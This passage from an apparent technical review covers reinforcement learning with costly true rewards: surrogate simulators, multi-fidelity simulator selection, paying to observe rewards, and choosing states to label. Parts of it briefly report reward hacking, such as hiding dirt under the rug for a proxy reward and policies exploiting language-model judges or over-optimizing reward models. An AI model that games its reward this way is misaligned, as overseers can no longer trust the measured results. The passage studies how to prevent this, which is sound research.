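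They then trained a neural network, called a surrogate model, to imitate the simulator. After 10 seconds of training on the surrogate, a new policy needed fewer than five runs of the real simulator. Ghasemloo and colleagues report a fourfold time saving when they count the 27 seconds spent training the surrogate, but their times add up to about 40 seconds, which makes the saving closer to threefold. Their figure also excludes the 200 simulator runs that supplied the surrogate's training data. At the same speed, those runs would take almost five minutes, so the surrogate saves time only if the runs already exist or engineers reuse it.

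Engineers can reuse the surrogate when the reward changes, because it predicts waiting times and other results from which a program can compute any new reward. After one such change, training with the surrogate took 90 seconds instead of 208. But the policy now needed 55 real runs to finish, perhaps because the surrogate had learned from situations an earlier policy encountered, and the new reward favored different ones.

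A program with several simulators can choose between them as it runs. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) describes a program that trains three policies on different random samples of recorded data and tracks the probability that each is the best. It then picks the simulator with the highest expected information gain, per unit of budget, about which policy is best. If this value is below 1/√(remaining budget), the program uses the most accurate simulator instead. For example, a run on a less accurate simulator that uses 1 unit of budget and has an expected information gain of 0.05 is acceptable until the remaining budget falls below 400.

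Sifaou and Simeone tested this method on a simulated running robot with three cheaper simulators, whose gravity was 1.25 to 2.75 times too strong. It did better than using one simulator throughout at every budget tested. Splitting the budget evenly among the simulators and moving from cheap to accurate ones worked almost as well with a large budget but much worse with a small one. They also proved that the average loss per unit of budget shrinks toward zero as the budget grows. But the proof assumes that cheap data never make the policy worse, so it doesn't cover cases where the simulator's errors do.

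### When early training on the wrong reward helps

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact condition for methods that improve a policy by imitating its own successful attempts. In any given state, it compares the true improvement from imitating success on the proxy with the improvement from imitating true success:

$$\frac{\text{gain from proxy}}{\text{gain from true reward}} = \text{relative signal strength} \times \text{correlation}$$

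The signal is stronger when the chance of success varies more between actions, relative to its average. The correlation measures how well the proxy and the true reward agree on which actions are better. If the proxy's signal is twice as strong and the correlation is 0.6, the gain is 1.2 times as large as with the true reward. If the correlation is 0.4, the gain is 0.8 times as large, and if the correlation is negative, the policy gets worse.

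The correlation weights actions by how often the current policy takes them, so it can change as the policy changes during training. In a filthy office, nearly everything that removes visible dirt also makes the room cleaner. Once the floor is almost clean, the easiest way to score higher may be to hide the remaining dirt under the rug, which weakens the correlation because the room gets no cleaner. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly classifies reward errors as harmful, harmless or helpful depending partly on the starting policy.

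Training on the true reward at the end may not correct what the policy learned from the proxy reward. Suppose training on the proxy reward has reduced the probability of the right action to 1 in 1,000 per attempt. If only 100 attempts can be measured with the true reward, there is about a 10% chance that any of them includes that action. The starting policy for the real arm reduced this risk because it still chose its actions with some randomness.

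It is also hard to predict how well a policy trained in a simulator that needs little compute will transfer. In 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues, simulated training data seemed more useful for a hopping robot when true gravity was twice the simulated value than when it was half.

### Paying to see a reward

Designers can also choose which attempts to score with the true objective. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied a program that earns a reward for every action but sees that reward only if it accepts a penalty. Its goal is to maximize total reward minus total penalties.

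In a bandit problem with fixed average rewards and a penalty for each observation, the best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good, because information is less useful when fewer choices remain. Deciding when to stop is difficult. Suppose option A has succeeded in 12 of 20 tries and option B in 10 of 20. One more success would raise B's average only from 0.50 to 0.52, still below A's 0.60, so a program that considers only the next observation would stop observing. But ten more observations might show that B is better.

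Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row it would take for B to catch up with A. Ten observations at a fee of 2 each would cost 20, so the program keeps paying as long as it expects to lose more than 20 by committing to A now. In tests with low and high fees, this rule was never quite the best, but it was more consistent than the alternatives.

When actions lead from one state to another, some rewards are never worth measuring. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so knowing the reward for that position can't change how anyone should play. In one test, a corridor split only at the end, so only the rewards in the last two states were worth measuring. Methods that estimated the value of each observation did well there, but in another environment they measured too many rewards. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and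 Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, where the path splits early and every later reward matters to the first choice.

Krueger and colleagues call these small experiments preliminary. The experiments also assumed that the program gets a measurement of the reward immediately after requesting it, so they don't cover the slow outcomes in the previous section. A program that has stopped requesting measurements won't detect later changes in the reward.

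### Which situations to label

If the rollouts already exist, the program can request a reward for any recorded situation. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to choose which situations to label, treating unlabeled rewards as zero or as the lowest possible value. No simple rule was best in every test.

One rule for choosing which states to label favored those that appeared most often in the data. In a game about walking past a cliff, with half the states labeled, this rule led to an average return of −166, compared with −1,236 for random choice. But in a task with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, random choice scored 0.7 and the frequency rule only 0.2. The doorway appeared rarely in the data, though every successful path went through it.

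Testing every possible set to find the best one is impractical. There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50, and testing them all at 2,000 per minute would take about 120,000 years. Building a set by repeatedly adding the most useful remaining state took only 950 tests and came close to the best result, but each test requires training a new policy and measuring its true return. The best sets included states along the best paths, states from which a policy could recover after a mistake, and states with penalties.

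In November 2026, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, introduced a method called SURE that needs no such tests. It trains a reward model on the labels bought so far and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. It then trains a policy, chooses 64 more situations to label, and repeats. Each candidate's score is

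$$\text{reachability} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty. Reachability is higher for situations from which the current policy tends to reach states that look valuable. Suppose one candidate has a reachability of 0.02 and σ² of 0.25, and another has 0.001 and 1. The first scores 0.004 and the second 0.0005, so SURE labels the first even though its reward is less uncertain.

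The table shows the share of recorded states that each method had to label to reach 90% of the return possible when every reward is known. IDRL, an earlier method, looks for labels that help distinguish between promising policies.

| Task | SURE | IDRL | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.12% | 0.26% | 1.47% | 0.50% | 1.79% |
| Large maze | 0.09% | 0.62% | 2.52% | 2.10% | 2.70% |
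| Running robot | 0.45% | 2.22% | 0.59% | 2.49% | 2.65% |

On the large maze, SURE needed roughly 3,600 labels, 30 times fewer than the 108,000 needed with random choice, but it used about 20 times as much computation. At one cent per label, it would save about $1,040, which would cover the extra computing only if the computing for random choice cost less than about $55. If each label required an hour of expert work, SURE would clearly be worth the extra computing. Its advantage in label count over the best alternative was smaller, about sevenfold on the large maze and only 1.3-fold on the running robot.

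Zhang and colleagues took existing datasets, hid the known rewards and revealed them on request, so the labels were exact, unlike many human judgments. SURE also can't add new behavior to the data, so no choice of labels can make up for recordings that don't cover what the best policy would do.

The method lowers predicted rewards where the reward model is uncertain. This gives some protection against the model's errors by discouraging the policy from entering those situations. But the uncertainty depends on which situations have labels, not on how accurately the model predicts their rewards. If the model can't distinguish a clean floor from a floor with a mess under the rug, labels for clean floors will reduce its uncertainty about both.

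### Keeping up with a moving policy

Choosing which answers to label also helps with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which answers people should compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a standard method that used 200,000. Better selection explains only part of the gain, because they also changed the training signal and updated both the reward model and the language model as labels arrived.

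True labels can also stabilize training on a model's own judgments. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that training a model on answers it treats as correct often collapses, so they obtain true answers for the questions where those should help most. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that policies trained for a long time on a language model's judgments learned to exploit them, but adding a small number of true rewards largely prevented this.

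New true measurements must be taken as the policy changes, however, or the proxy becomes unreliable, as Chen and Han's chip-timing predictor did. Refreshing a reward model with new labels helps, but the benefit can be brief. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new expert feedback realigned the proxy each time, but when the proxy had learned only from the experts' numerical scores, the policy over-optimized it again within 200 training steps of every refresh.
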